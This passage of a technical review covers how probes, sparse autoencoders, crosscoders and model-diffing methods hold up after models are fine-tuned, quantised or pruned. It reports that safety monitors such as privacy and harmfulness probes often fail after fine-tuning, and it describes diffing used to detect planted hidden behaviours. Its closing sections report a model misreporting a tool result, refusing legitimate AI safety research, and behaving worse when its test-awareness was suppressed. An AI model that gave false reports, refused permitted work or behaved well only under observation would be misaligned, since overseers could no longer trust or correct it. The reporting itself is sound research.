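| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Quantisation, unlike fine-tuning, is meant to keep the model's outputs the same, and in these tests it also left the probes' directions nearly intact. QLoRA looks worst, but it was tested only with a safety adapter, while the LoRA figures average over three kinds of adapter. It would be fairer to compare QLoRA with the safety LoRA alone.

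### Which monitors fail

The choice of monitor mattered almost as much as the choice of update. Large drops occurred in 57% of the cells for the privacy monitor, 36% for harmfulness, 21% for high stakes and 8% for refusal.

These rates understate the risk from fine-tuning because they include the quantisation cells, and quantisation caused only 16 large drops in the whole study. Even if all 16 affected the privacy monitor, that monitor would have had a large drop in at least 82% of its fine-tuning cells. The refusal monitor had a large drop in at most 12% of its fine-tuning cells.

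The privacy monitor may be fragile because it detects small details of the text, which Duan suggests a network may store in directions that fine-tuning easily shifts. The study's design also put this monitor at a disadvantage, because one of the three LoRA adapters, in both its separate and merged forms, trained the models to rewrite text without personal information. But retraining a behaviour doesn't always make its monitor unreliable, since the refusal probes remained stable even after safety training.

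Developers usually set a monitor to raise few false alarms, and its detection rate at that setting can drop sharply even when AUC barely changes. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the high-stakes monitor's detection rate fell by a median of 12 percentage points after an update, while its median AUC fell by only 0.014.

The 1,680 fine-tuning cells provide less evidence than their number suggests, because they test only eight different adapters, four for each model. The merged and unmerged versions of an adapter count as one here because they change the model's calculations in almost the same way, and they failed in nearly the same cells. A small check with other safety adapters gave similar results. Duan is the only author of the preprint, both models are small by current standards, and the high-stakes monitor is artificial. The contrast between quantisation and fine-tuning is large enough to hold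 despite these limitations, but the exact percentages may not carry over to other models.

### Predicting which probes will fail

Retesting every monitor after every update requires labelled examples and computing time. Duan therefore trained statistical models to predict the change in AUC from information available beforehand, such as the kind of update, the layer, the probe's original accuracy and how far apart the two classes were in the original activations.

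A simple lookup table is a strong baseline, because a developer who knows that privacy probes usually fail after LoRA can predict that failure without a statistical model. A fair test compares the predictor with the lookup table on cases outside the predictor's training data. The results table gives the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes, where 1 is a perfect ordering and 0 is no better than chance.

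| Left out of the predictor's training | Best lookup table | Best predictor |
|---|---|---|
| One update | 0.632 | 0.724 |
| One family of updates | 0.581 | 0.717 |
| One monitor | 0.617 | 0.669 |
| One model | 0.643 | 0.669 |

Duan had required an improvement of at least 0.05, which the predictor achieved in every case except the new model. That exception matters to anyone who hopes to apply these results to a different network. With only two models, the predictor had to learn from one and predict the other. The method is more promising for a developer with a long history of updates to a single model. When there was time to retest only 30% of the cells, the predictor's ranking found as many as 38 percentage points more of the large drops than the alternatives did, though a low predicted risk does not prove that a monitor works.

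### Repair by realignment

A stale probe may have failed because the information is gone or because the network now encodes it in a different direction. Duan tested this by training new probes on the updated activations in 42 cells. The new probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC, so the information was usually still there.

This makes it possible to repair the old probe with little effort. The developer runs the same unlabelled inputs through the old and new models and records the activations in pairs, h from the old model and h′ from the new one. The developer then fits a map A from new activations to old ones, for example by least squares, which minimises the sum of ‖Ah′ − h‖² over all the pairs. Finally, the developer applies the old probe to Ah′ instead of h′.

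In the earlier example, an update turned the direction for "ragged border" from (1, 0) to (0, 1). The fitted map would turn it back, and the January probe would work again. The supplier could fit the map without labels or old photographs by running this month's photographs through both networks. It would need January's weights to do this, so it should keep them.

Duan tried the repair on 216 cells. In 105 of them the probe was not stale enough to need it, and realignment repaired the other 111. The criterion for repair was lenient, since a probe only had to regain half of its lost AUC or rise above 0.70. A probe that fell from 0.95 to 0.80 and recovered to 0.88 would count. Typical results were much better. Privacy probes returned to between 0.853 and 0.861 (originally 0.855), and harmfulness probes to between 0.954 and 0.958 (originally 0.951). When Duan mismatched the pairs or used a random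 rotation, the probes got worse, so the gain depends on matching each input's old and new activations.

If the inputs used to fit the map contain nothing like the rare cases that a monitor is meant to catch, the map could be accurate on average but still wrong for those cases. A few labelled examples of them would be enough to check.

### Why the repair failed in the continual-learning study

The realignment result is compatible with the Split CIFAR-10 experiment for several reasons, although the two seem to conflict. In that experiment, Masip and colleagues built new output layers from the features' current vectors and recovered little of the lost accuracy because the features had faded.

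Duan added one small adapter to a large pretrained model, which probably still needed most of its old features. Masip and colleagues used a small network, and its training did less to preserve features that only the earlier tasks used.

A faded feature can also sometimes be repaired. If "ragged border" shrinks to a tenth of its length but stays at right angles to the other features, a map can restore it by multiplying that direction by ten. This also multiplies the noise in that direction by ten, so the repair works only if the faded signal is still clearly stronger than the noise. If other features overlap with it, enlarging the signal also enlarges their interference.

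The methods also differed. Duan fitted the map directly to pairs of activations, while Masip and colleagues relied on a crosscoder's approximation of the features. The decisive test of whether the information remains is to train a new classifier with labels on the updated activations. Duan's new probes passed this test. Until someone runs it on the CIFAR-10 network, the failed repair there is weak evidence that the information was lost.

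### A dictionary across five generations of training

An SAE dictionary describes thousands of directions, so it can become stale in more ways than a probe can. Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, followed SAEs through five generations of training in which each language model learned only from text generated by its predecessor. For each generation, they also trained a control model with the same settings on the same amount of real text. The clinic's network would move towards training on its own output if doctors began copying its answers into the monthly labels.

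The team used Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, with about five million tokens per generation. They tested the original SAE on each new model, first unchanged and then after further training on that model's activations.

To analyse staleness mathematically, they replaced the SAE with a simpler linear autoencoder, which keeps the k directions in which activations vary most and discards the rest. Let P₀ be the projection onto the directions that were best originally, P_t the projection onto the best ones now, and Σ_t the current covariance matrix, which records how much the activations vary in each direction. The extra error from keeping the old dictionary is:

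S = tr[(P_t − P₀)Σ_t]

Here tr, the trace, adds up a matrix's diagonal entries. Suppose there are two dimensions and the autoencoder keeps one. The activations now have a variance of 4 along the best direction and 1 at right angles to it, and training has turned the best direction by 30 degrees. The steps are:

1. An up-to-date dictionary keeps a variance of 4 and loses 1.
2. The old direction keeps 4cos²30° + 1sin²30° = 3 + 0.25 = 3.25, and loses 1.75.
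3. The staleness penalty is 4 − 3.25 = 0.75.

A 10-degree rotation would give a penalty of only 0.09, so small rotations do little harm at first. The dictionary becomes stale because the important directions move. Larger activations alone would not have this effect, since the penalty would be zero if both variances grew and the directions stayed the same.

The gap between the synthetic-text models and their controls widened with each generation. Pythia's original SAEs reconstructed the activations less and less accurately, regardless of their size or design. In Gemma, reconstruction worsened slightly at layer 5, moderately at layer 12 and greatly at layer 19. Training the SAEs further removed most of the reconstruction gap for both models.

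All these figures measure how much more harm training on synthetic text did than training on real text. A model trained on real text therefore scores zero damage by definition, even if its SAE is also somewhat stale. The clinic trains on new photographs with doctors' labels, which is closer to the real-text control, so it can't use these results to estimate how quickly its own explanations become outdated.

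### Good reconstruction with scattered features

Refitting the SAE restored reconstruction but did not always restore the usefulness of single entries. Gupte, Cai and colleagues measured this on 35 classification tasks, such as identifying the topic of a news article. For each task they trained one classifier on the one, two or five most relevant entries and another on all the entries. In Pythia, the classifiers with a few entries remained worse than in the control even after refitting, while those with all the entries showed little or no loss. The information was still in the SAE's output but was spread across more entries.

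This can happen in the linear model. If the columns of W are the dictionary's directions, the reconstruction of h is WWᵀh. Replacing W with WQ, where Q is a rotation, leaves the reconstruction the same for every input, because QQᵀ is the identity matrix and so (WQ)(WQ)ᵀ = WQQᵀWᵀ = WWᵀ. The entries, however, change from z to Qᵀz.

For example, let the first entry stand for "asymmetrical" and the second for "several colours", and rotate the dictionary by 45 degrees.

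| Mole | Entries before | Entries after |
|---|---|---|
| Only asymmetrical | (1, 0) | (0.71, −0.71) |
| Only several colours | (0, 1) | (0.71, 0.71) |

The first entry now has the same value for both moles, so its old label is useless. A classifier that uses both entries can still recover asymmetry exactly, as 0.71 times the first minus 0.71 times the second. Reconstruction error would not reveal this change.

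A real SAE's penalty on active entries discourages this scattering, so the argument proves only that features can scatter, as the team acknowledges. In Gemma, refitting largely repaired the classifiers that used few entries, and tests that switched entries off gave mixed results. The difference between the models may be partly technical. Gemma's training used low-precision numbers, which can round very small updates to zero, so it may have changed less. The team trained each sequence of models only once, and a second run might give different results.

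### Dictionaries that transferred well

Other studies are more encouraging, particularly on pruning, which sets a share of a model's weights to zero to save computation. Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, pruned half the weights in Gemma-2-2B's main layers. At one layer, the SAE trained on the original model still explained 86.7% of the variance in the pruned model's activations, compared with 88.3% for an SAE trained from scratch on the pruned model. Reusing the original SAE may well be worth that difference, since it saves the computation needed to train a new one.

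How well an SAE fits a model after pruning depends heavily on the pruning method. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights, while Wanda also considers how large each weight's inputs usually are. For example, a weight of 0.1 with a typical input of 50 contributes 5, while a weight of 0.5 with a typical input of 1 contributes only 0.5, but magnitude pruning would remove the first weight before the second. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) applied Google's published SAE for Gemma 3 1B to pruned versions of the model. The SAE left 1.1% of the variance unexplained in the original model, 2.4% after Wanda removed half the weights, and 7.7% after magnitude pruning removed half.

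Single features fared worse than these averages. In Gupte, Zhang and Khalili's tests on the middle layers of Gemma-2-2B, magnitude pruning lowered a standard score for how well the SAE preserves the model's predictions only from 0.989 to 0.964, but it lowered a second score from 0.305 to 0.130. The second score measures whether switching off selected entries corrects a classifier that has learned a false association, such as one between gender and profession. Pruning with Wanda left the first score intact but lowered the second to 0.240, about a fifth lower than before pruning.

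Quantisation can also damage features in ways that averages don't show. Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, compared each SAE entry's activations before and after rounding the weights, and counted the entry as surviving if the two correlated above 0.9. In Gemma-2-2B, 99% of the active entries survived at 8 bits, 81% at 7, 51% at 6 and 12% at 4. Yet at 7 bits the model predicted text slightly better than before rounding.

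This does not necessarily contradict the finding that probes survive quantisation, even at 4 bits. The SAE study used the simplest kind of rounding, and commonly used methods are more careful. The tests also measure different things. A probe keeps its AUC as long as it ranks inputs in the right order, while an SAE entry must reproduce its old activations closely. Entries that never became very active were the most likely to fail, and a monitor for a strongly encoded property doesn't depend on those. Quantisation may therefore be safe for the clinic's probes but not for its dictionary.

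The evidence for chat-tuned models also depends on the measure. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) used SAEs trained on the base version of Gemma-2-2B to replace activations in both the base and chat versions. This raised the prediction loss by 0.863 in the base model and 0.886 in the chat model, so the SAEs fitted both about equally well.

*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) compared Gemma 3 1B before and after fine-tuning on 2,000 examples of a reasoning task. At a late layer, the activations had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 with the originals, but the SAE entries had a similarity of only 0.56. Chopra takes the first figure as a sign that the activations look nearly identical. However, two vectors of equal length with a cosine of 0.96 are 16 degrees apart and differ by 28% of their length, which is enough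 to push many entries above or below the threshold at which they become active.

An old dictionary may therefore reconstruct a model's activations well enough and still be unreliable for determining whether "ragged border" was active in one patient's photograph. The supplier should separately test each entry it mentions to doctors.

### Whether circuits survive fine-tuning

There are two ways to check whether an old circuit is still valid after an update, and they can give different results. One is to run the old circuit in the new model and see whether it still performs the task. The other is to search for a circuit again in the new model and compare its parts with those of the old one.

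*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) took the first approach. It identified the attention heads that Llama-7B uses to keep track of the things a text describes (entity tracking), then tested the same heads, without adjustment, in three fine-tuned versions of the model. Fine-tuning mostly strengthened the existing mechanism. Gupte, Cai and colleagues describe this and a related study as finding substantial reuse of existing mechanisms.

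*Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) took the second approach. It scored every connection by its estimated influence on the model's predictions, kept the top 5% before and after fine-tuning, and compared the two sets. The early layers changed very little. Most of the added and deleted connections were in the middle layers, and most of the added nodes were in the middle and later layers.

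Both results can be true, because a circuit can keep its main components while the connections around them change. Comparing lists of components also exaggerates change near the cut-off for inclusion. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) ranks a model's components separately for each input and includes a component in the circuit if it ranks near the top for at least a set share of inputs. If that share is 80%, a component that qualified for 81 of 100 photographs in January and 79 in June would drop out, although its role had hardly changed. The supplier should therefore run the old circuit in the updated model before concluding from a new list that the old circuit is no longer valid.

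These studies concern language models, most of which had been trained on huge amounts of text before fine-tuning. Such models may have more stable mechanisms than a small image classifier that trains on new photographs every month.

### Whether attributions survive retraining

An attribution describes one output of one version of the network. A heat map that explains why the network referred a patient in January remains correct after an update. It is out of date only if someone uses it to explain what the updated network would do in June.

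An update can change an attribution much more than the output it explains. In the earlier example, where the referral score rises with dark pigment x up to a ceiling of 1, a mole with x = 1.05 scores 1 and pigment gets an attribution of zero. If an update raises the ceiling to 1.1, the score rises only to 1.05, but the gradient goes from 0 to 1 and the attribution from 0 to 1.05.

Variation among equally accurate models is another reason for caution, because retraining can replace one such model with another. A model updated from the old weights will probably stay closer to the original than one trained independently, so comparisons between independent models may overstate the problem.

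After each update, the supplier could easily recalculate the pixel attributions for its reference photographs and compare the new heat maps with the January ones. It should withdraw a general claim such as "the network mainly looks at the border" if most of the new maps no longer support it. Attribution graphs are harder to renew, because the supplier would first have to check the dictionary they rely on.

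## Comparing two versions of a model from the inside

Checking every old explanation after an update is laborious, and explaining the whole network again takes even more work. Model diffing compares the internals of the old and new versions and tries to explain only what changed. The usual argument for it, given in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025), is that fine-tuning takes far less computation than the original training, so it should change the model less, and a small change should be easier to explain than a whole model.

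### What a comparison assumes

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) compares model diffing to how software developers review changes to a program without rereading all of it. But those developers can read the old code. Given the faults of current dictionaries, probably nobody understands January's mole classifier, and without that understanding, a complete list of what changed by June still leaves most of June's network unexplained.

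A comparison can still be useful if there is other evidence about the old version. Suppose doctors had checked January's network on several thousand patients. The clinic would mainly want to know whether June's network differs in a way that makes those results out of date. Answering that doesn't require a full explanation of either network. However, the comparison would not reveal a fault that both versions share, such as relying on rulers in the photographs.

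Small changes can also add up. If each monthly update turns the direction for "ragged border" by 3 degrees the same way, each change looks harmless, but after a year the direction has turned by 36 degrees. The supplier should therefore compare each new version with January's as well as with last month's.

Diffing mainly saves analysts time, because they only have to study the features that differ. It does not always save computing time. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) describes some of the methods, including the crosscoder, as "computationally prohibitive".

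### How a crosscoder works

A crosscoder, the tool that Masip and colleagues used to study forgetting, is a sparse autoencoder trained on two or more models at once. With two versions of a network, it works as follows:

1. The supplier runs the same photograph through both networks and records the activations of one layer in each, h_old and h_new.
2. The crosscoder combines them into a single sparse list, z = S(½(E_old h_old + E_new h_new)). E_old and E_new are learned matrices, and S sets all but the strongest entries to zero.
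3. A separate decoder for each network rebuilds its activations from that shared list: ĥ_old = Σⱼ zⱼdⱼ,old + b_old and ĥ_new = Σⱼ zⱼdⱼ,new + b_new.
4. Training adjusts all the matrices to make both reconstructions as accurate as possible.

Entry j therefore has one activation, zⱼ, but two directions, dⱼ,old and dⱼ,new. If a network has no use for the entry, its direction should shrink towards zero length. Analysts compare the two lengths with a ratio:

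Rⱼ = ‖dⱼ,new‖ / (‖dⱼ,new‖ + ‖dⱼ,old‖)

The invented values below show how to read it.

| Entry | Length in old network | Length in new network | R | Usual reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Asymmetrical" | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | Shared |
| "Ragged border" | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.33 | Shared, but weaker in the new network |
| "Camera glare" | 0 | 0.8 | 1.00 | Only in the new network |
| "Body hair" | 0.9 | 0 | 0.00 | Only in the old network |

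The ratio doesn't measure direction, so an entry can score 0.50 even if its direction differs greatly between the two versions. Analysts can check for this by measuring the angle between the two directions.

### Features wrongly labelled as new

Minder and colleagues found two ways the length test can go wrong. Both come from the original crosscoder's loss, which controls sparsity by penalizing each entry by zⱼ(‖dⱼ,old‖ + ‖dⱼ,new‖) instead of limiting how many entries are active.

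In complete shrinkage, the penalty removes a weak feature from one decoder. Suppose "surgical ink" has a true length of 1 in the new network and 0.4 in the old one, and its activation is 1. If nothing else overlaps with it, a decoder length d adds (a − d)² + λd to the loss, where a is the true length and λ is the weight of the penalty. The loss is lowest when d is a − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 1, the new decoder gets a length of 0.5 and the old one gets zero. R is then 1.00, so the feature looks entirely new, although the old network represents it at 40% of its strength in the new one.

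In latent decoupling, other entries rebuild the old network's version of a feature. For example, the crosscoder could store "ragged border" as one shared entry with a length of 1 in both networks, or as a separate entry for each network, each with a length of 1. The total penalty is 2 either way, so the loss does not favour the shared entry, and a feature that never changed may appear once as "only old" and again as "only new".

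Shi and colleagues describe a follow-up experiment that supports this concern. Adding the two decoder lengths in the penalty encourages exclusive entries, while using their joint length, √(‖d_old‖² + ‖d_new‖²), produced none. If the new length is 1, raising the old one from 0 to 0.1 increases the penalty by 0.1 under the sum but only about 0.005 under the joint length. The number of exclusive entries therefore depends partly on how researchers write the penalty. The follow-up also found nearly equal numbers of exclusive entries in the two models and left this unexplained. Decoupled pairs could account for it, since each pair adds one to each model's count.

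To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues measure how well a supposedly new entry explains the old network's activations. They find the scaling factor β_old that brings zⱼdⱼ,new closest to h_old, find β_new the same way for h_new, and take the ratio β_old/β_new. For surgical ink, this is 0.8/2 = 0.4, the correct relative strength. They also recommend a different sparsity rule, BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest entries across a batch of inputs. It doesn't directly penalize length, and discourages duplicates because they take up places that other features could use.

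The team tested both kinds of crosscoder on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. The original kind labelled 3,176 entries as specific to the chat model, but most failed the check. Most of the chat-specific entries from the BatchTopK crosscoder passed. They included entries for false statements by the user and for several kinds of request that the model refuses.

The researchers then fed the base model's activations into the later layers of the chat model and measured the gap between the resulting predictions and the chat model's own. When they swapped in the chat model's version of the part of the activations that the crosscoder could reconstruct, the gap shrank by 59% over full responses and by 78% over the first nine tokens tested. But swapping in only the part it could not reconstruct did slightly better over full responses. The crosscoder therefore misses much of what makes the chat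 model different, particularly later in a response.

Even a correct "new" label can mean either that fine-tuning created the feature or that an old feature now responds to different inputs. A crosscoder cannot distinguish these cases because both networks share one activation per entry.

### Refitting one dictionary

Stage-wise refitting trains an ordinary SAE on the old model and then continues its training on later data and models. Each entry starts from its previous direction, so analysts can see how far it turns. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes an order of training that separates the effects of new data from those of new weights:

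1. Train the SAE on the old model.
2. Refit it on the old model with the new data.
3. Refit it on the new model with the old data.
4. Refit it on the new model with the new data.

Fine-tuning probably introduced the features that appear only in step 4. If a feature for camera glare appears in step 2, the old network could already represent glare, but its training data contained little of it. This rule misses some features that the update created, because any that also respond to old photographs would already appear in step 3.

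*Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues, 2026) applied a version of this to a language model after its developers trained it to process images. The researchers refitted existing SAEs and measured the angle between each entry's old and new directions. About 5% of more than a million entries were both active on images and among the quarter that had turned the most. The researchers chose the one-quarter cut-off, so the 5% does not measure how much training changed the model.

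Refitting also requires most of the old dictionary to remain usable. SAEs refitted on text left 0.5% of the variance unexplained on average, compared with 3.7% for those refitted on images. In early layers, the image version's directions turned so far that an entry might no longer represent the same thing, so the team focused on the text version.

### Subtracting activations

A simpler method needs no dictionary. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), which applies the method to finding hidden backdoors, writes the average difference at position p of a text as:

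δ_p = E[h_new,p(x)] − E[h_old,p(x)]

The averages are over ordinary texts x. Averaging removes detail that varies from text to text, but it can also hide real changes. If an update raises the activation for "ragged border" by 1 on half of the photographs and lowers it by 1 on the other half, the average difference is zero.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues, October 2025) tested this method on 33 language models that had been deliberately changed. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six had been trained on harmful advice, six had learned to play a game in which they hid a secret word, and one had picked up a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers. The models ranged from 1 billion to 32 billion parameters.

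The team averaged the differences over 10,000 ordinary texts, using only the first five tokens and the middle layer. They translated these averages into likely words, and also added the averages to the fine-tuned model's activations while it wrote. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the words included "culinary", and adding the averages made the model write about cakes in reply to unrelated requests.

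The team tested whether these clues were useful by giving them to GPT-5 agents that had to work out what each model had learned. Some agents could also send a limited number of prompts to both versions. Another language model graded the answers from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 generally required identifying the broad topic, and a grade of 4 or more required specific details.

| Agent | Prompts allowed | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
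|---|---|---|---|
| With activation differences | 5 | 91% of models | 30% |
| With activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Without them | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The advantage is large, especially since the agent without access to the differences could send ten times as many prompts. But identifying a topic is much easier than identifying what a model learned about it, which even the best agent did for fewer than a third of the models.

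The researchers think the traces are a form of overfitting. When every training document is about baking, for example, a model can lower its loss by always favouring that subject. When they removed the difference direction, all three models they tested got worse at predicting the fine-tuning data, and two got better at predicting ordinary text.

### Delta-Crosscoder

A standard crosscoder often misses narrow changes because they contribute little to reconstruction error, so shared features take most of the active places. In March 2026, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, addressed this by adding a term to the loss:

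L_Δ = ‖(h_new − h_old) − Σⱼ zⱼ(dⱼ,new − dⱼ,old)‖²

The sum includes only the 80% of entries that the researchers reserved for differences between the models. The other 20% are for shared features and cannot be used to explain the change. The researchers also had each model answer general prompts, then ran both models on both sets of answers. Because fine-tuning affects how a model answers, these answers are more likely to show what changed.

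They tested Delta-Crosscoder on ten models with planted changes of the same four kinds. For each model, they took the three entries with the most extreme length ratios and checked whether strengthening or weakening them changed the planted behaviour, and whether the texts that activated them most strongly fitted it. Delta-Crosscoder found a suitable entry in all ten models. An earlier crosscoder with designated shared features succeeded on six, and standard BatchTopK crosscoders on four or five (the paper gives both figures for one of them).

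The paper describes the other methods' failures as false positives, but they are missed changes. A better test of false positives compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. All the length ratios were between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method did not report a false difference. But this was an easy test, because identical models compute the same activations for the same text. Comparing two models trained on similar harmless data in a different order would be a harder test.

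The planted behaviour was not always new to the model. When the team strengthened the baking entry in the original model, the model affirmed the false claim that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, which it otherwise rejected. Fine-tuning may therefore have made an existing direction easier to activate. The results were weakest for the model trained to express a love of cats. Strengthening the cat entry in the original model produced more text about animals in general, with no clear preference for cats.

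### How few features change

If an update changes only a few features, diffing could save a lot of work. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SAE as a Crystal Ball* by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 817 mathematics problems. They applied the same SAE, which had 28,672 entries, to the model before and after fine-tuning. The 100 entries that changed most, about 0.35% of the dictionary, accounted for 25% of the total change. Setting the most changed entries to zero quickly reduced the model's accuracy in mathematics, while zeroing random entries did not.

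This is a real concentration, but three-quarters of the change was spread over the other entries. The comparison with random entries is also weak, since most SAE entries are inactive on any text and zeroing them would have little effect. A fairer comparison would zero entries that are just as active on mathematics problems but changed little. The method also assumes that the old SAE still fits the new model, so it could miss changes that the old SAE cannot represent.

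Zhang and colleagues could partly predict the changes before fine-tuning. They put worked solutions in the original model's prompt and recorded which entries responded most. Of the top 100, 57 were also among the 100 that fine-tuning changed most. The predictions were much less accurate for reinforcement learning. The clinic could not use this method because its image classifier has no prompt.

### When a new search changes the architecture

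Suppose the supplier reruns its search after a year and gets a network with 20 layers instead of 12 and 512 activations per layer instead of 256. The supplier can't subtract the old activations from the new ones or refit the old SAE, because the layers have different numbers of activations. Equal numbers would not help, because the seventh neuron in one network has no particular relation to the seventh in the other.

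A crosscoder can handle this because each network has its own encoder and decoder. It needs only pairs of activations for the same input. Jiralerspong and Bricken were the first to apply one across architectures. They used the middle layer of each model, which is a reasonable guess, but the two layers may not do similar work. They also had to align text that the models split into tokens differently. The supplier could avoid a similar problem with image patches by comparing layers that summarise the whole photograph.

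Standard crosscoders tend to favour shared features, so Jiralerspong and Bricken divided the dictionary into three groups in advance. One group can reconstruct only the activations of model A, another only those of model B, and the third those of both. An entry reserved for A therefore has a decoder length of exactly zero in B. In an artificial test with 2,048 known concepts, of which 102 belonged to only one model, this design recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder did, but it usually also mislabelled more entries as exclusive. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this a good trade for safety work, where missing a dangerous feature is worse than checking a harmless one.

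They then compared Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3-8B. An entry reserved for Qwen controlled how closely its answers followed the Chinese Communist Party's positions. Qwen originally refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square, but it gave a more truthful answer when the researchers suppressed this entry. An entry reserved for Llama controlled claims of American superiority. When they compared GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model, they found an entry that made GPT-OSS refuse requests for copyrighted material. They had not known about this difference beforehand, so the method can find unexpected differences.

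To check that such entries were exclusive, they fitted a separate linear map from one model's activations to the other's and used it to translate each entry's direction. They then strengthened the original and translated directions in their respective models. If the two models' behaviour changed differently, the entry probably had no simple counterpart. All of these entries got the highest exclusivity score. This means only that Llama has no equivalent direction for following the Party's positions, and it may still have the concept.

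Most entries the method marked as exclusive did not correspond to meaningful differences in behaviour. Some findings also depended on the random seed. The broad Party entry appeared in all three runs of the main set-up, but the American one appeared in only two. The researchers choose how many entries to reserve for each model, so that number is not evidence of how much the models differ.

The clinic's case would be harder in one respect. Llama and Qwen come from different companies and learned from different data, while the supplier would train both of its networks on similar photographs for the same task. Any differences would probably be subtler, and some could be due to chance. As a control, the supplier could train the new design twice and compare the two resulting networks. If they differed from each other as much as from the old network, the supplier would have no reason to attribute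 the differences to the new architecture.

### From planted changes to broad retraining

Most of this evidence comes from models with one narrow, planted change. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* warns against treating such models as typical. The traces shrank considerably when Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues added one ordinary text for every ten fine-tuning texts. When they added as many ordinary texts as fine-tuning texts, the agent's average grade no longer rose above 2. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left few traces or none.

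Comparing outputs may work better when the fine-tuning data are mixed with ordinary text. Kocher and colleagues run both models on the same ordinary texts and count the tokens that the fine-tuned model favours more than the original does. Their method found more relevant tokens than activation differences did at every mixture they tried, up to two ordinary texts for each fine-tuning text. It also works across architectures, provided both models use the same tokens.

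On a model trained to hold 52 odd beliefs and hide them, one pass found tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs. But the tokens are only clues. One was "Kotlin", a programming language, and an auditor without the list of beliefs would still have to find out that the model believed reward models penalise nullable types in Kotlin code. Like the Jacobian lens, the method would be of little use for the clinic's classifier, which has only two outputs.

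The crosscoder study of Gemma is the best evidence here about broad training, since chat training changes many behaviours at once. It found interpretable features but left much of the difference between the two models unexplained. Crosscoders therefore seem better at finding some of the changes from a broad update than at ruling out others.

The clinic's updates probably fall between the two cases. They cover many kinds of mole, but one month's photographs might all come from a new camera. If the overfitting explanation is right, the camera would leave a strong trace that could hide a smaller but more important change, such as less reliance on ragged borders. In the language models, narrow training that followed chat training similarly dominated the combined difference.

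The supplier could measure this risk by planting a fault. It would copy a normal monthly update, relabel some photographs so that rulers predict a referral, and give the resulting network to an analyst who doesn't know about the fault. If the analyst missed it, a comparison that found nothing in the real update would offer little reassurance.

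## Checks on model internals during training and before release

An interpretability check consists of a question about a model's internals, a stated method for answering it, and a stated consequence that depends on the answer. For the mole classifier, the question might be whether the network relies on rulers. The supplier could switch off the network's ruler feature while it classifies 500 held-out photographs, count how many referrals change, and withhold the update if more than ten do.

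That check can block a release, which it could not do if the supplier only printed the count in the update's documentation. The supplier has to set the limit beforehand, because after seeing 14 changed referrals it might decide that 14 is acceptable. An earlier check can also lead the supplier to correct its training data.

Anthropic publishes a long safety report, called a system card, with each major Claude model. These cards describe many analyses of the models' internals, but they are weak evidence of what other laboratories do.

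### The analyses of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) covers three main tools. The first is an SAE for a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. The team looked for its features for concepts such as deception by comparing pairs of texts in which only one text involved the concept. The second tool is attribution graphs, which trace how features contributed to one output. The third is an activation oracle, a copy of the model that the team fine-tuned to take the activations at one token as input and describe them in text.

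The team trained the sparse autoencoder on one snapshot of the model and confirmed that its reconstruction error and sparsity stayed stable on other snapshots. This is a sensible test of whether the autoencoder is out of date, but it doesn't show that each feature's label still fits.

The attribution graph was most useful when the model misreported the result of a calculation. A software tool returned 492, the correct answer was 491, and the model reported that the tool had returned 491. The graph showed that the model had already computed 491 while reading the question, and that this earlier result outweighed the tool's. Features for deception became active after the model had written the wrong report, as a consequence of the error. An analyst who looked only at the list of active features could have concluded that these features caused the error and that the model had lied deliberately.

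Other cases were simpler.

| Behaviour | What the internals suggested |
|---|---|
| Early versions answered some English prompts in another language | The activations represented a guess at the user's native language long before the model wrote in it |
| The model refused reasonable requests to help with AI safety research | Features for harmful and deceptive requests were active on the request itself, so the refusal was probably a misjudgement and not a pretext |
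| The model worked out that an answer was 24 but kept writing 48 | A "say 48" feature was active while the model read the problem, because training had rewarded the wrong answer |

According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), text descriptions of activations helped researchers find the training data that had caused the language switching.

None of these findings blocked the release. Anthropic reports increases in some kinds of misaligned behaviour, but none large enough to affect its deployment assessment. It based the model's safety level mainly on tests of dangerous capabilities, and used the analyses of internals to inform the report and help diagnose faults.

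### Whether the model treats a test as a test

Behavioural tests are less informative if a model behaves well only because it has detected a test. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because the model's output so often included suspicions that it was being tested.

To look for this problem inside the model, Anthropic researchers recorded activations on pairs of prompts, one describing a test and one an ordinary conversation, and subtracted one set from the other to get a direction. They then reran the behavioural tests while pushing the model's activations in the opposite direction. Pushing against one of the four directions they tried moderately increased misaligned behaviour, mainly cooperation with harmful requests. Rates of blackmail and research sabotage stayed near zero.

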